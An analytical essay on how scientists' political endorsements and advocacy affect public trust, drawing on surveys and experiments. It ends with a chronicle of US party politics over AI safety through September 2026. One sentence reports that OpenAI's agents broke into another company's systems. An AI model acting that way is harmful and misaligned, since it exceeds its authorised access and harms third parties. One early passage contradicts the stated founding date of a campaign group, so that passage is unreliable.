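The evidence is mixed on whether a permanent role inside a party helps an organisation to last. The groups formed to defeat Bush in 2004 ended with the campaign, as the Johnson group had in 1964, while 314 Action has work in every election. But UCS has lasted much longer without formally joining a party, and Science Debate carried on through at least three presidential elections. SEA closed even though it had given up the partisan work that made other scientists avoid it.

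Recurring work and a steady source of money seem to matter more to these organisations' survival than ties to a party. UCS has members, and always has another weapon or regulation to study. 314 Action has new candidates every two years and donors who want Democrats to win. SEA had famous advisers, but by 2009 it had neither a president to oppose nor an obvious group of donors who needed it.

Having a clear opponent also helps with recruitment. Eos' *Hundreds of Candidates Put the Science in Political Science* reports that 314 Action received nearly three times its usual number of applications from would-be candidates for 2026. The group has only ever raised money while Trump was president or a leading contender for the office. The campaign group Stand Up For Science was founded in February 2025, just after an election, in response to Trump's cuts to scientific agencies, so it has had years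 rather than weeks to organise against him.

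## What surveys, donation records and experiments show, 1974 to 2026

Nobody measured whether Goldwater's voters trusted scientists less after 1964, or whether Reagan's did after the SDI boycott. But a national survey has regularly measured Americans' confidence in the scientific community since the 1970s, though it can't separate the effect of scientists' campaigning from that of other events. In recent years, researchers have also run experiments in which they tell only some participants about a scientist's political act. This isolates the effect of that act, but the experiments measure it only minutes later.

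### Conservatives' confidence since 1974

The General Social Survey asks people whether they have "a great deal of confidence, only some confidence, or hardly any confidence" in the people running the scientific community. In *Politicization of Science in the Public Sphere* (2012), Gauchat analysed 30,802 responses from 1974 to 2010. Conservatives had more confidence than liberals or moderates in 1974 and less than either group by 2010. The share of conservatives with a great deal of confidence fell from 48% to 35%, according to *Study* (2012), a WGBH news report on the findings. Liberals and moderates showed no significant change.

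Gauchat tested whether conservatives' confidence in science fell suddenly, after Reagan's election in 1980 or during George W. Bush's presidency, and found that a gradual decline fitted the data better. A gradual decline is hard to attribute to any one campaign by scientists. The difference between conservatives and liberals had already become statistically significant in the early 1980s, before physicists organised their boycott of SDI. Conservatives with university degrees lost confidence too.

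Conservatives and Republicans overlap, but the gap between the parties opened later. Gauchat found no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats over the period as a whole. Republicans were more trusting than Democrats until about 2000 and fell behind around 2008, according to *The Strange New Politics of Science* in Issues in Science and Technology. In 2021, 65% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans had a great deal of confidence in the scientific community.

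The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how values shape beliefs about risk, objected that Gauchat's finding depends on one possible answer to one part of a survey question. Gauchat did combine "only some" with "hardly any", so a conservative's move from "a great deal" to "only some" counted as a loss of trust. Across all groups and years, only 6.6% of people said "hardly any". *The surprising truth about trust in science* reports a similar pattern in the years up to 2024. The share of Americans with at least some confidence stayed above 80% for fifty years, while the share with a great deal fell sharply in 2022. The survey therefore shows that conservatives became less enthusiastic about scientists, not that they came to reject them.

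Researchers also disagree about the cause. Gauchat pointed to the growth of conservative think tanks and media that compete with universities, and to scientists' larger role since the 1970s in regulating industry. Cofnas, Carl and Woodley of Menie, in *Does Activism in Social Science Explain Conservatives' Distrust of Scientists?*, argue that conservatives lost trust because they noticed some fields, especially in social science, taking up liberal activism. The survey can't settle this, because its question is about "the scientific community" and doesn't distinguish sociologists from physicists.

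A third explanation is that the parties exchanged voters. According to Harvard Kennedy School, groups that have always trusted scientists less, such as rural, religious and less educated Americans, moved towards the Republicans, which accounts for much of the widening gap in trust between the parties. If so, much of the long-term change would have happened even if nobody had changed their mind about scientists.

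### The fall in Republican confidence during the pandemic

Pew Research Center asks a different question, whether people have confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, report Pew's latest survey, which covered 5,111 adults in October 2025. The table gives the share with at least a fair amount of confidence. Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

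| Survey | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 85% | 91% | 6 |
| December 2021 | 63% | 90% | 27 |
| October 2023 | 61% | 86% | 25 |
| October 2024 | 66% | 88% | 22 |
| October 2025 | 65% | 90% | 25 |

Republican confidence in scientists fell by 22 points in twenty months and has changed little since. Voters switching parties can't explain a drop that fast, and scientists' endorsements of Joe Biden in the autumn of 2020 don't explain it well either. Confidence had fallen about eight points by November 2020, over a period that began well before the main endorsements. It fell the other 14 points during the following year, when Americans were arguing about vaccines, masks and school closures.

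*Political polarization of trust in science* (2026) argues that the pandemic years continued a long polarisation on both sides and were not a general crisis of trust. That may be right over several decades, but in Pew's figures the lasting change since 2019 is almost all among Republicans. The share of Democrats with a great deal of confidence rose from 43% in January 2019 to 55% in November 2020, then fell back to 44% by October 2025. The Republican share fell from 27% to 13% and stayed there.

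Republicans can doubt scientists' motives and still support funding their research. In the 2025 survey, 76% of Republicans said government investments in research were worthwhile, compared with 93% of Democrats. The parties differ more on whether scientists should take an active role in policy debates, which 73% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans favored in 2019. Pew found a similar division five years later, as reported in Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024). Scientists who campaign are therefore doing something that most Democrats approve of and most Republicans do not, even if they don't endorse a candidate.

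### Where scientists' political donations go

Americans who give to federal candidates must usually state their employer and occupation, and the Federal Election Commission publishes the records. University and college employees gave about 40% of their donations to Republicans from 1984 to 2000, but under 10% by 2021. From 2016 onwards, professors gave about 5% of their donations to Republicans, and Ivy League professors gave about 2%.

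The shift away from Republicans extended beyond liberal campuses to staff at Christian colleges and to scientists and engineers at ten large energy companies. Those scientists and engineers gave half their donations to Republicans between 2008 and 2012 but only about 10% between 2018 and 2020. The companies' executives remained much more likely to support Republicans, so working for an oil company does not seem to have kept scientists in the party.

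Donation records cover only donors, who are probably more partisan than their colleagues. Online fund-raising has also brought in many small donors, so recent years are not strictly comparable with the 1990s. A 2009 Pew survey of scientists found that 55% called themselves Democrats, 32% independents and 6% Republicans. Democrats still far outnumbered Republicans, but the survey also found a large group of independents that the donation records do not show.

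The order of events suggests that scientists' donations did not start the decline in conservatives' confidence in science. Confidence was already falling in the 1980s, when university employees still gave two-fifths of their political donations to Republicans, and donations shifted toward Democrats only after 2000. Many scientists probably stopped supporting Republicans because the party's leaders had begun to dispute research on climate change and, later, on Covid-19. The evidence is imperfect because the donation records before 2002 do not separate scientists from other university staff.

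Scientists' attachment to the Democrats may still have deepened the distrust once it existed. The share of conservative Republicans who thought of scientists as liberal rose from 28% in 2009 to 42% in 2014. Few of them had probably read donation records, but they had noticed that most scientists sided with the Democrats.

### The research that each party cites

Low trust among voters would matter less to scientists if politicians still used their work. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examined 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearings since 1995 and about 191,000 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological position. It matched their references to a database of scientific papers.

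Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited an average of 196 more scientific papers in the next two-year Congress. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones. But Republican committees, like Democratic ones, cited more science over time, in the same decades that conservative voters were losing confidence in scientists.

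The parties also cited different papers. Only 5 to 6% of the papers appeared in both Republican and Democratic documents, about half as many as one would expect if party made no difference. For example, of two think-tank papers on the minimum wage, the left-leaning one drew mostly on research about how a higher wage affects the distribution of income, and the right-leaning one on research about lost jobs. Only one of the 62 papers they cited appeared in both. The overlap has been low throughout the period and has not shrunk, so recent endorsements and marches did not cause the low overlap.

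Furnas and colleagues also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government, including congressional staff, officials, lobbyists, political journalists and judges. In this group, 96% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans trusted scientists at least partially to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. These Republicans trusted scientists more than ordinary Republican voters did, which suggests scientists' access to government may hold up better than their reputation with the public.

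The respondents also rated two scientific organisations. About 61% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans considered the National Academies very trustworthy on public policy. The figures were 41% and 8% for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, whose journal *Science* published the study. Democrats as well as Republicans rated the Association lower than the Academies, so some of the difference may be because fewer people knew it well. Republicans may also have trusted it less because it campaigns more openly for research than the Academies do.

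Counting citations has other limits. A committee can cite a paper to support a decision it has already made. Scientists are mostly Democrats and may choose subjects that interest Democratic politicians more, which would give Republicans less to cite. A follow-up, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), found that the papers both parties use are concentrated in subjects such as taxation, health costs and drug prices, and are scarce in climate, inequality, race and gender. Both parties cited computer science papers at only 20 to 25% of the expected rate. Think-tank documents that cited papers both parties use later received 37% more citations in other policy documents, and 65% more if the think tank was right-leaning. Furnas and Wang stress that these are correlations, but the figures give no support to the idea that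 a conservative institute loses influence by using research that Democrats also use.

### The March for Science

On 22 April 2017, three months after Donald Trump first took office, scientists and their supporters marched in Washington and several hundred other cities. The organisers called the march nonpartisan and endorsed no candidate. But many marchers were angry about the new administration's proposed research cuts and its position on climate change. Some scientists had warned that the public would see the march as a protest against a Republican president.

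The political scientist Matthew Motta compared Americans' attitudes shortly before and after the march. Liberals felt more warmly towards scientists afterwards and conservatives felt less warmly, so an average over everyone would have shown little change. Opinions of scientific research itself hardly changed, which suggests that conservatives reacted to scientists as a political group and did not conclude from the march that research was worthless.

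Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, classes Motta's study as observational, meaning that nobody was randomly assigned to hear about the march. Anyone in the country could hear about it, and other news that spring could also have affected opinion. Motta's comparison covers only weeks, so it can't show whether conservatives still felt cooler towards scientists a year later.

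### *Nature* endorses Joe Biden

In the autumn of 2020, *Nature*, *Scientific American*, the *Lancet* and 81 American Nobel laureates endorsed Biden for president. The *New England Journal of Medicine* called the country's leaders "dangerously incompetent" and urged voters to remove them, but did not endorse Biden, *Scientific American* reported. It was the journal's first editorial of this kind in 208 years. In 2024, *Scientific American* endorsed Kamala Harris, and Ball's *Should science be free from politics?* describes complaints from some scientists.

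Zhang tested the effect of *Nature*'s endorsement in an online experiment with 4,260 Americans in July and August 2021. Half of them, chosen at random, read a summary of the editorial, which criticised Trump's handling of the pandemic. The other half read about a new design for *Nature*'s website and print edition. Both groups read that *Nature* is one of the most prestigious scientific journals in the world. Everyone then answered questions about the journal, the candidates and American scientists. Zhang analysed answers from 3,885 participants who preferred Trump or Biden.

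The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Social scientists usually call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.

| Belief | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| American scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| American scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |

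All four losses among Trump supporters were statistically significant, but among Biden supporters only the gain in the first row was. *Nature* lost a great deal of trust among Trump supporters and gained little among Biden supporters. Scientists who had no part in the editorial also lost a little trust. Learning of the endorsement did not make Trump supporters significantly more doubtful that humans cause climate change.

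The loss was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely that *Nature* would endorse anyone as among those who were sure it had. This suggests that these supporters were learning something new about the journal, not just reacting to a reminder of politics. The first endorsement by a body known for neutrality may therefore cause a larger loss than the fifth by a body that always endorses Democrats.

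Zhang found little evidence that *Nature*'s endorsement changed anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump. But opinions were hard to change by then, because the election was nine months past and both men had been in the news almost every day. The editorial might have had more effect on an undecided voter in October 2020.

Papadopolous, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reanalysed Zhang's data with different statistical methods in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*. They confirmed the large loss of trust in *Nature* but found weaker evidence that trust in scientists in general fell. They did not repeat the experiment with new participants, so any peculiarity of the original sample would affect their results too.

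### What the endorsement did to 100 supporters of each candidate

Near the end of Zhang's survey, participants could ask for an article on how well vaccines worked against new variants of Covid-19. They could choose to get it from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic (a large American hospital group), news websites, several of these or none. The Delta variant was spreading at the time, so people had a practical reason to want good information.

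Among Trump supporters who had read about the new design, 37% asked for *Nature*'s article. The endorsement reduced this by 14.2 percentage points, to 23%.

Among Biden supporters who had not read about the endorsement, 56 out of 100 asked for the article. Zhang reports that reading about it raised requests in this group by 0.048 standard deviations. A standard deviation on this yes-or-no choice is about 50 percentage points, so the rise is two to three people per 100, to 59, which is small enough to be chance. *Nature* would have had 93 readers among the 200 people without the endorsement and 82 with it. The average fall of about six people per 100 combines a fall of 14 among Trump supporters with a slight rise among Biden supporters.

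A rougher calculation is possible for trust in scientists generally. Pew found that 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in 2025. If trust is normally distributed, a fall of 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations would lower that share by about five or six percentage points. For Democrats, the estimated effect would raise the share from 90% to 91% at most. These figures give only a rough sense of the effect's size, because Zhang and Pew asked different questions and not all Trump supporters are Republicans, or the reverse. Few Republicans can have read the summary of *Nature*'s editorial, but even if all of them had, the loss would have been about a quarter of the 22-point fall in Republican confidence between April 2020 and December 2021.

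### *Nature*'s reply

In March 2023, *Nature* answered Zhang's study with an editorial defending its endorsement. The editorial argued that "inaction has costs, too" and promised that "when the occasion demands it, we will continue to do so" (The Washington Times, 2023). *The State of Nature* (2023), a critic's article in Quillette, includes a longer extract, in which the journal thinks it should speak when candidates have a record of causing harm, dismiss facts, or threaten scholars' independence.

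Zhang rejected the claim that inaction does harm, based on data that are limited on this point. They show that *Nature* lost readers on one side and had no measurable success in persuading anyone, but they can't show how a president affects research or public health. If an endorsement had even a small chance of keeping a harmful candidate out of office, it could be worth a large loss of trust. *Nature* would still need evidence that its endorsement changes votes, and the study of its editorial provided none.

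*Science Shouldn't Be Political* sets much the same burden of proof. It accepts that politically engaged research can be objective, but argues that scientists should generally avoid political involvement unless the benefit to science outweighs the loss of trust. *Nature* would presumably say that the 2020 election met this test. The disagreement is then about how often elections meet it and who decides whether one does.

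### Advocating a policy

Most scientists who enter politics argue for a policy and never endorse a candidate. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues showed about 1,200 American adults one of six versions, chosen at random, of a post by a fictional climate scientist. One version only reported a scientific finding, and others went further, as far as urging a specific policy.

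People found the scientist about equally credible in five of the six versions of the post, including the one where he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power stations. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. No version changed trust in climate scientists as a group.

This result is somewhat reassuring for a climate scientist considering public support for carbon limits, but the experiment tested only one post by one invented person, with no opponent to answer him. The main results are also averages over all participants, so they would not show a loss among conservatives if liberals had gained as much.

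The nuclear exception is hard to explain by party, because Republicans have long supported nuclear power. Some people may have thought that a climate scientist was speaking outside his field, or they may just have disliked nuclear power. If dislike was the reason, the scientist lost credibility because people disagreed with the policy, and the effect would have been different for an audience that favoured reactors.

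### Political posts on social media

In *Politicized Scientists* (2025), Alabrese, Capozza and Garg studied a case between these two, scientists who make their politics known without campaigning for anyone. They first used language models to classify the Twitter posts of 97,737 American academics between 2016 and 2022. They found that 44% of the academics had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate, immigration, income redistribution or race, compared with 7% of other American users.

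They then asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included political posts based on real ones. The percentages below compare each academic's average rating with a neutral academic's.

| Academic's apparent politics | Credibility | Willingness to read the academic's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Democratic | −11% | −11% |
| Moderately Democratic | −7% | −5% |
| Moderately Republican | −9% | −8% |
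| Strongly Republican | −39% | −42% |

A second sample of 2,000 people produced the same main results, and the averages again combine very different reactions. Democratic participants rated neutral and Democratic scientists about equally and Republican scientists lower. Republican participants generally favoured moderately Republican scientists. They had less confidence in strongly Republican ones, but still more than in Democratic ones. Republicans penalise a strongly Democratic scientist but Democrats do not, so she loses little on average.

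The penalty for strongly Republican scientists was more than three times as large as the penalty for strongly Democratic ones. This counts against the idea that scientists' usual alliance with the Democrats is especially damaging. Scientists who became closely identified with the Republicans would probably gain some listeners on the right, but on these figures they would lose more on the left. Surprise may also have contributed to the larger penalty, since people rarely see professors post strongly conservative opinions.

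In a further test, the researchers used only economists and separated the effect of posting research on a politically sensitive subject from that of posting a direct sign of party loyalty. Republicans found an economist less credible for merely sharing research with left-leaning implications, and a left-leaning political signal lowered credibility further. The first effect suggests that scientists may not avoid the problem by sticking to their findings.

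The researchers also surveyed 128 scientists from several countries, who expected a larger penalty than the experiment found and thought it more acceptable to express opinions within their own field than outside it. Scientists who overestimate the penalty may stay quiet on questions where the public would have listened to them.

The study's main weakness is that participants rated profiles they had been asked to look at. On a real social network, many would never see the posts, or would see them only from academics they already liked.

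### Why the results differ

*Nature* lost a great deal of trust by endorsing a candidate, while the climate scientist in Kotcher's study lost none by calling for limits on carbon dioxide. The most obvious explanation is that an endorsement tells people which party a scientist wants to win. A Trump supporter can accept that a climatologist's research led him to favour carbon limits. He will find it harder to accept that research led a scientist to vote for Biden, because that is also a vote for Biden's positions on taxes, abortion and everything else.

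But how much a policy statement reveals about its writer's party depends on how far the parties have divided over the issue. If someone posts in favour of abortion rights, most Americans would guess how they vote, even if the post names no candidate. As the parties divided over climate change, a call for carbon limits came to reveal more about a scientist's likely vote, so Kotcher's result may not hold for an audience in 2026.

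The experiments also differ in what they measure. Zhang found large effects on trust in the journal that made the endorsement, but the effects on trust in scientists in general were about a fifth as large. Kotcher and colleagues found no effect on climate scientists as a group. Most of the damage therefore seems to fall on the person or organization that takes the political position. A scientific society seems to risk less when its members campaign under their own names than when its officers make an endorsement in the society's name.

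Surprise may explain part of the pattern. *Nature* lost the most credibility among people who had not expected it to endorse a candidate, and strongly Republican academics, who are rare, lost more than strongly Democratic ones. The call for nuclear power may also have been unexpected from a climate scientist. This explanation is a guess that fits several results, but only Zhang measured expectations directly. If it is right, organisations that openly exist to support one party, such as 314 Action, have less credibility to lose than a journal or an academy.

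### What a single survey session cannot measure

Zhang did not follow up to learn whether Trump supporters who turned down *Nature*'s article in August 2021 had forgotten about the endorsement by September or still distrusted the journal years later. The comparison group probably included people who had already heard about the endorsement in 2020, which would make the measured effect somewhat smaller than the real one.

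The yearly surveys cannot fill this gap, but they show no sign that each new endorsement causes another collapse in confidence. *Scientific American* endorsed Harris in September 2024. That October, 66% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, compared with 61% a year earlier and 65% a year later. Perhaps few Republicans heard about the endorsement, or those who would lose confidence over such things had already lost it. Confidence might also have recovered further without the endorsement.

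None of these experiments measured the effect on legislation, which is even harder to study. Researchers can't randomly choose which Congresses deal with scientists who endorsed their opponents, as they can choose which survey participants read an editorial. The closest evidence is the citations in committee documents, which show what politicians read or wanted to appear to have read, but not how they voted on any bill.

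Trust in scientists isn't enough to predict the fate of a policy, as Congress's response to President Trump's budget of May 2025 shows. The budget proposed drastic cuts to research. Republicans controlled both chambers, and Republican confidence in scientists was about 20 points below its level of early 2020. Yet Congress worked on bills that would reject some of the cuts. Members had reasons to protect research that had little to do with their feelings about scientists, including universities and laboratories in their own districts.

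## AI safety and the American parties, 2022 to September 2026

Before 2022, artificial intelligence played little part in party politics. The AI safety movement (the researchers, organisations and donors who seek to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI) was small. The dangers it warned of, such as AI systems escaping human control or helping someone to build a biological weapon, seemed remote to most politicians. In September 2026 President Trump called the alarm about AI a Democratic hoax, though by then several Republican senators were working on laws to address the same dangers.

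### Bankman-Fried's money and an Oregon primary

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, followed effective altruism, a movement that tries to determine how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Its donors have paid for much of the work on AI safety. Bankman-Fried disclosed about $40 million in political donations for the 2022 elections, mostly to Democrats. His super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates, spent more than $10 million to support Carrick Flynn in a Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon.

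Flynn had worked on AI policy, but the super PAC said its cause was preventing pandemics, and AI hardly came up in the race. His rivals attacked the outside money. In May he lost to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, by about two to one.

FTX collapsed that November, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. After the collapse, he claimed that he had given about as much to Republicans as to Democrats, in ways that hid his name. Another FTX executive had openly given Republicans more than $20 million. The disclosed donations may therefore have made Bankman-Fried look more partisan than he was. The scandal badly hurt effective altruism's reputation, but there is little sign that it made AI a partisan issue, since neither party had yet taken a position on AI that voters would notice.

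### Biden's order and the fellows in Washington

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the government about their safety tests. It also dealt with discrimination, workers' rights and privacy.

Earlier that month Politico had reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying AI specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, whose main funders, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, were also large donors to Democrats. The critics in the story thought that talk of human extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already doing, and that strict licensing would protect the leading companies from competitors. They did not complain that the fellows were Democrats. Trump's advisers later made the complaint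 about protecting leading companies too, and added the charge of partisanship.

### What had already divided state legislators

States had been regulating AI for several years by then, and their experience suggests which AI issues divide the parties. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied AI laws that three states enacted between 2019 and 2022.

In Idaho, a Republican sponsored a bill to regulate the software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. The bill first required proof that the software was free of bias. Some legislators denied that racial bias was a problem, so he dropped that requirement and required only that the public be able to inspect how the software worked. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would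 review their video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring some employers to report applicants' race.

In 2021, Colorado passed a law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms in a party-line vote. The next year it restricted the use of facial recognition by police and schools with votes from both parties, including some of the Republicans who had fought the insurance law. Six academics testified in favor of the facial recognition restrictions and none testified against them, while no academics testified on the insurance law. This is mildly encouraging for scientists who hope to persuade both parties, but the two laws also differed in other ways. For example, the insurance industry sent about a dozen witnesses to oppose the first.

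Jacobson and her colleagues also surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. About 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats wanted formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators invited took part, so the percentages are rough. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which used surveys from 2022 and 2023, found the same pattern among local officials, with the parties differing more over policy than over what AI was likely to do.

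Biden's order included both safety tests for powerful models and measures against discrimination. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. That phrase fits the discrimination measures much better than the safety tests, but a president can't easily repeal only half of an order he has campaigned against, and Trump repealed the tests along with the rest.

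### Cooperation in 2024

Congress was still fairly united. House leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, which produced 85 recommendations at the end of 2024. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, told NOTUS, a political news site, that all 24 members had co-sponsored the recommendations. In the Senate, a bipartisan group proposed spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safe, but little followed, according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

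The biggest fight over catastrophic AI risk in 2024 was among Democrats. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against mass-casualty disasters. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who was campaigning for Trump, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it in September.

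### Trump's repeal and Vance's speech in Paris

Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later Vice-President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The government's AI Safety Institute, which Biden had set up to test models, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and continued to test them.

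Vance's speech was an unusually clear party cue because it linked the word "safety" with the previous administration and with European regulators. But few voters follow summits, and the speech probably had more effect on Republican officeholders than on voters. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that Trump's hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress".

### The 99–1 vote

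In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on most state and local AI regulation into their tax bill. This was a form of pre-emption, in which a federal law prevents states from making or enforcing their own rules. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Republican senators opposed the moratorium less strongly than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz of Texas, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee failed. NOTUS's account suggests that criticism of the proposal had by then left Senate Republicans almost no choice. The vote was mainly about issues other than catastrophic risk. Blackburn wanted to protect children and her state's musicians, and 17 Republican governors objected to losing their power to make laws.

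Republican leaders could not get pre-emption through Congress that year. They tried again in the autumn, and Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, found the party openly split. Trump then directed his advisers by executive order to draft a "minimally burdensome" national policy for Congress to pass. In March 2026 the White House published a framework that McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, describes as mostly about overriding state rules, with some federal protection for children.

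Meanwhile, states kept passing AI laws. Newsom signed a milder law in September 2025 that requires AI companies to report safety incidents within 15 days, and New York's Democratic governor signed a stricter one three months later. Some Republicans wanted similar rules. A Republican in Utah sponsored a bill that would have required leading AI companies to publish safety plans, but the White House opposed it in February 2026.

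### Anthropic and the administration

Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI researchers in 2021, has campaigned for regulation more openly than its main competitors. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, called it a "left-wing" company and accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means getting the government to write rules that hurt a company's competitors. Sacks also said Anthropic had kept Democratic-aligned staff to lobby for Biden's AI policies, according to *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026).

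Sacks had some evidence for the second charge. Anthropic had hired several officials from Biden's administration, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had visited Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, to support banning sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China, which Trump wanted to allow. The first charge is weaker. Anthropic supported California's 2025 law, but that law puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes Anthropic but not the start-ups it was accused of wanting to hurt.

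The dispute became much more serious when the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures as probable retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it heard the case.

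The Pentagon reasonably argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use a product within the law. That argument would justify ending the contract, but it does not explain why other agencies also had to stop using Claude, or why Trump described the company's politics when he gave the order. Trump stated his motive publicly, whereas historians have had to infer Nixon's motive in dealing with his science advisers from diaries and memos.

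The episode is less useful as evidence about the AI safety movement, because Anthropic is a company with government contracts and the dispute was about surveillance and weapons. But voters who heard about it learned that the best-known safety-minded AI company was on bad terms with a Republican president.

The administration accepted some oversight. By June 2026 federal experts were testing advanced models before release, by arrangement with the companies. AIPI (2026), an advocacy group that polls voters on AI, said in a survey question that the tests covered cyberattacks, biological weapons and other threats to national security. Around the same time, Trump signed an executive order that gave the government somewhat more oversight of AI companies. These measures resembled parts of Biden's order, but the administration presented them as national security measures and avoided calling them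 AI safety.

### The NOTUS survey of Congress

In June 2026 NOTUS published an article classifying as many members of Congress as possible by their attitude to AI. Its author, Anusha Mathur, used public statements and bills to sort members into "positive", "critical" and "mixed", then emailed every member to ask whether she had got it right. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements.

She found enough material on 256 members, just under half of Congress. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. In each party, fewer than 15% took the opposite view from most of their colleagues.

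Mathur calls her method "inherently subjective". Her first version put about a dozen more Democrats in the critical group. After she wrote to them, their press officers called and emailed to say that "critical" was too simple, and she moved those members to "mixed". The change affected about 9 percent of the 134 Democrats in the survey, and without it the Democrats would have looked about as united as the Republicans. The complaints also showed that many Democrats did not want to look hostile to AI. The only Republican who asked for a change wanted to look more positive about it.

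The survey does not measure concern about catastrophic risk. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, counted as positive because he wanted faster permits for AI infrastructure, and Mathur cites a remark about privacy by Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, as an example of a critical statement. A senator could hold both views and also fear that AI might escape human control. The survey is better evidence that the parties had come to differ over AI companies and over regulation in general.

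The parties also continued to cooperate. *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy Penta Group, lists several examples from June of that year. Warren and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, jointly demanded that data centres disclose their energy use, and a House committee passed an AI security bill 29 to 0. Penta warns that such alliances could break up when the parties have to agree on enforcement.

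### September 2026

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said on television that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of other leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXAI, supported him.

Trump responded by writing that the "AI Hoax" of the "Radical Left Dumocrats" was like their "Global Warming Scam". Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse", and Sacks spoke of an orchestrated media campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion column *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning* (2026). The "Radical Left" label did not fit Musk, who had spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024, or Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, who appeared with Bernie Sanders that week at a meeting of people alarmed by AI.

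Democratic leaders wanted Congress to act urgently but had not agreed on what to do. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described proposals ranging from a ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, to a new select committee. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, said AI companies could slow themselves down without a law.

Other Republicans disagreed with him. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill requiring companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. Hawley was investigating OpenAI after its agents broke into another company's systems, and John Kennedy of Louisiana wanted to require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei had convinced him that "we must slow down development".

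Basu thought the divide between Trump and the Democrats made agreement on federal regulation almost unimaginable that year, and probably until early 2029. He allowed that narrow bipartisan measures might still be possible, though Trump could veto them. Beyer told AP that several bills already had enough support in Congress and that the problem was "very much a leadership issue". If Beyer was right, the main obstacle was the president and the Speaker rather than their whole party. The House then adjourned until after the elections.

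On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. But it committed Trump to the idea that somebody should check what the companies were doing, two weeks after he had called the danger a hoax.

### Voters before the election

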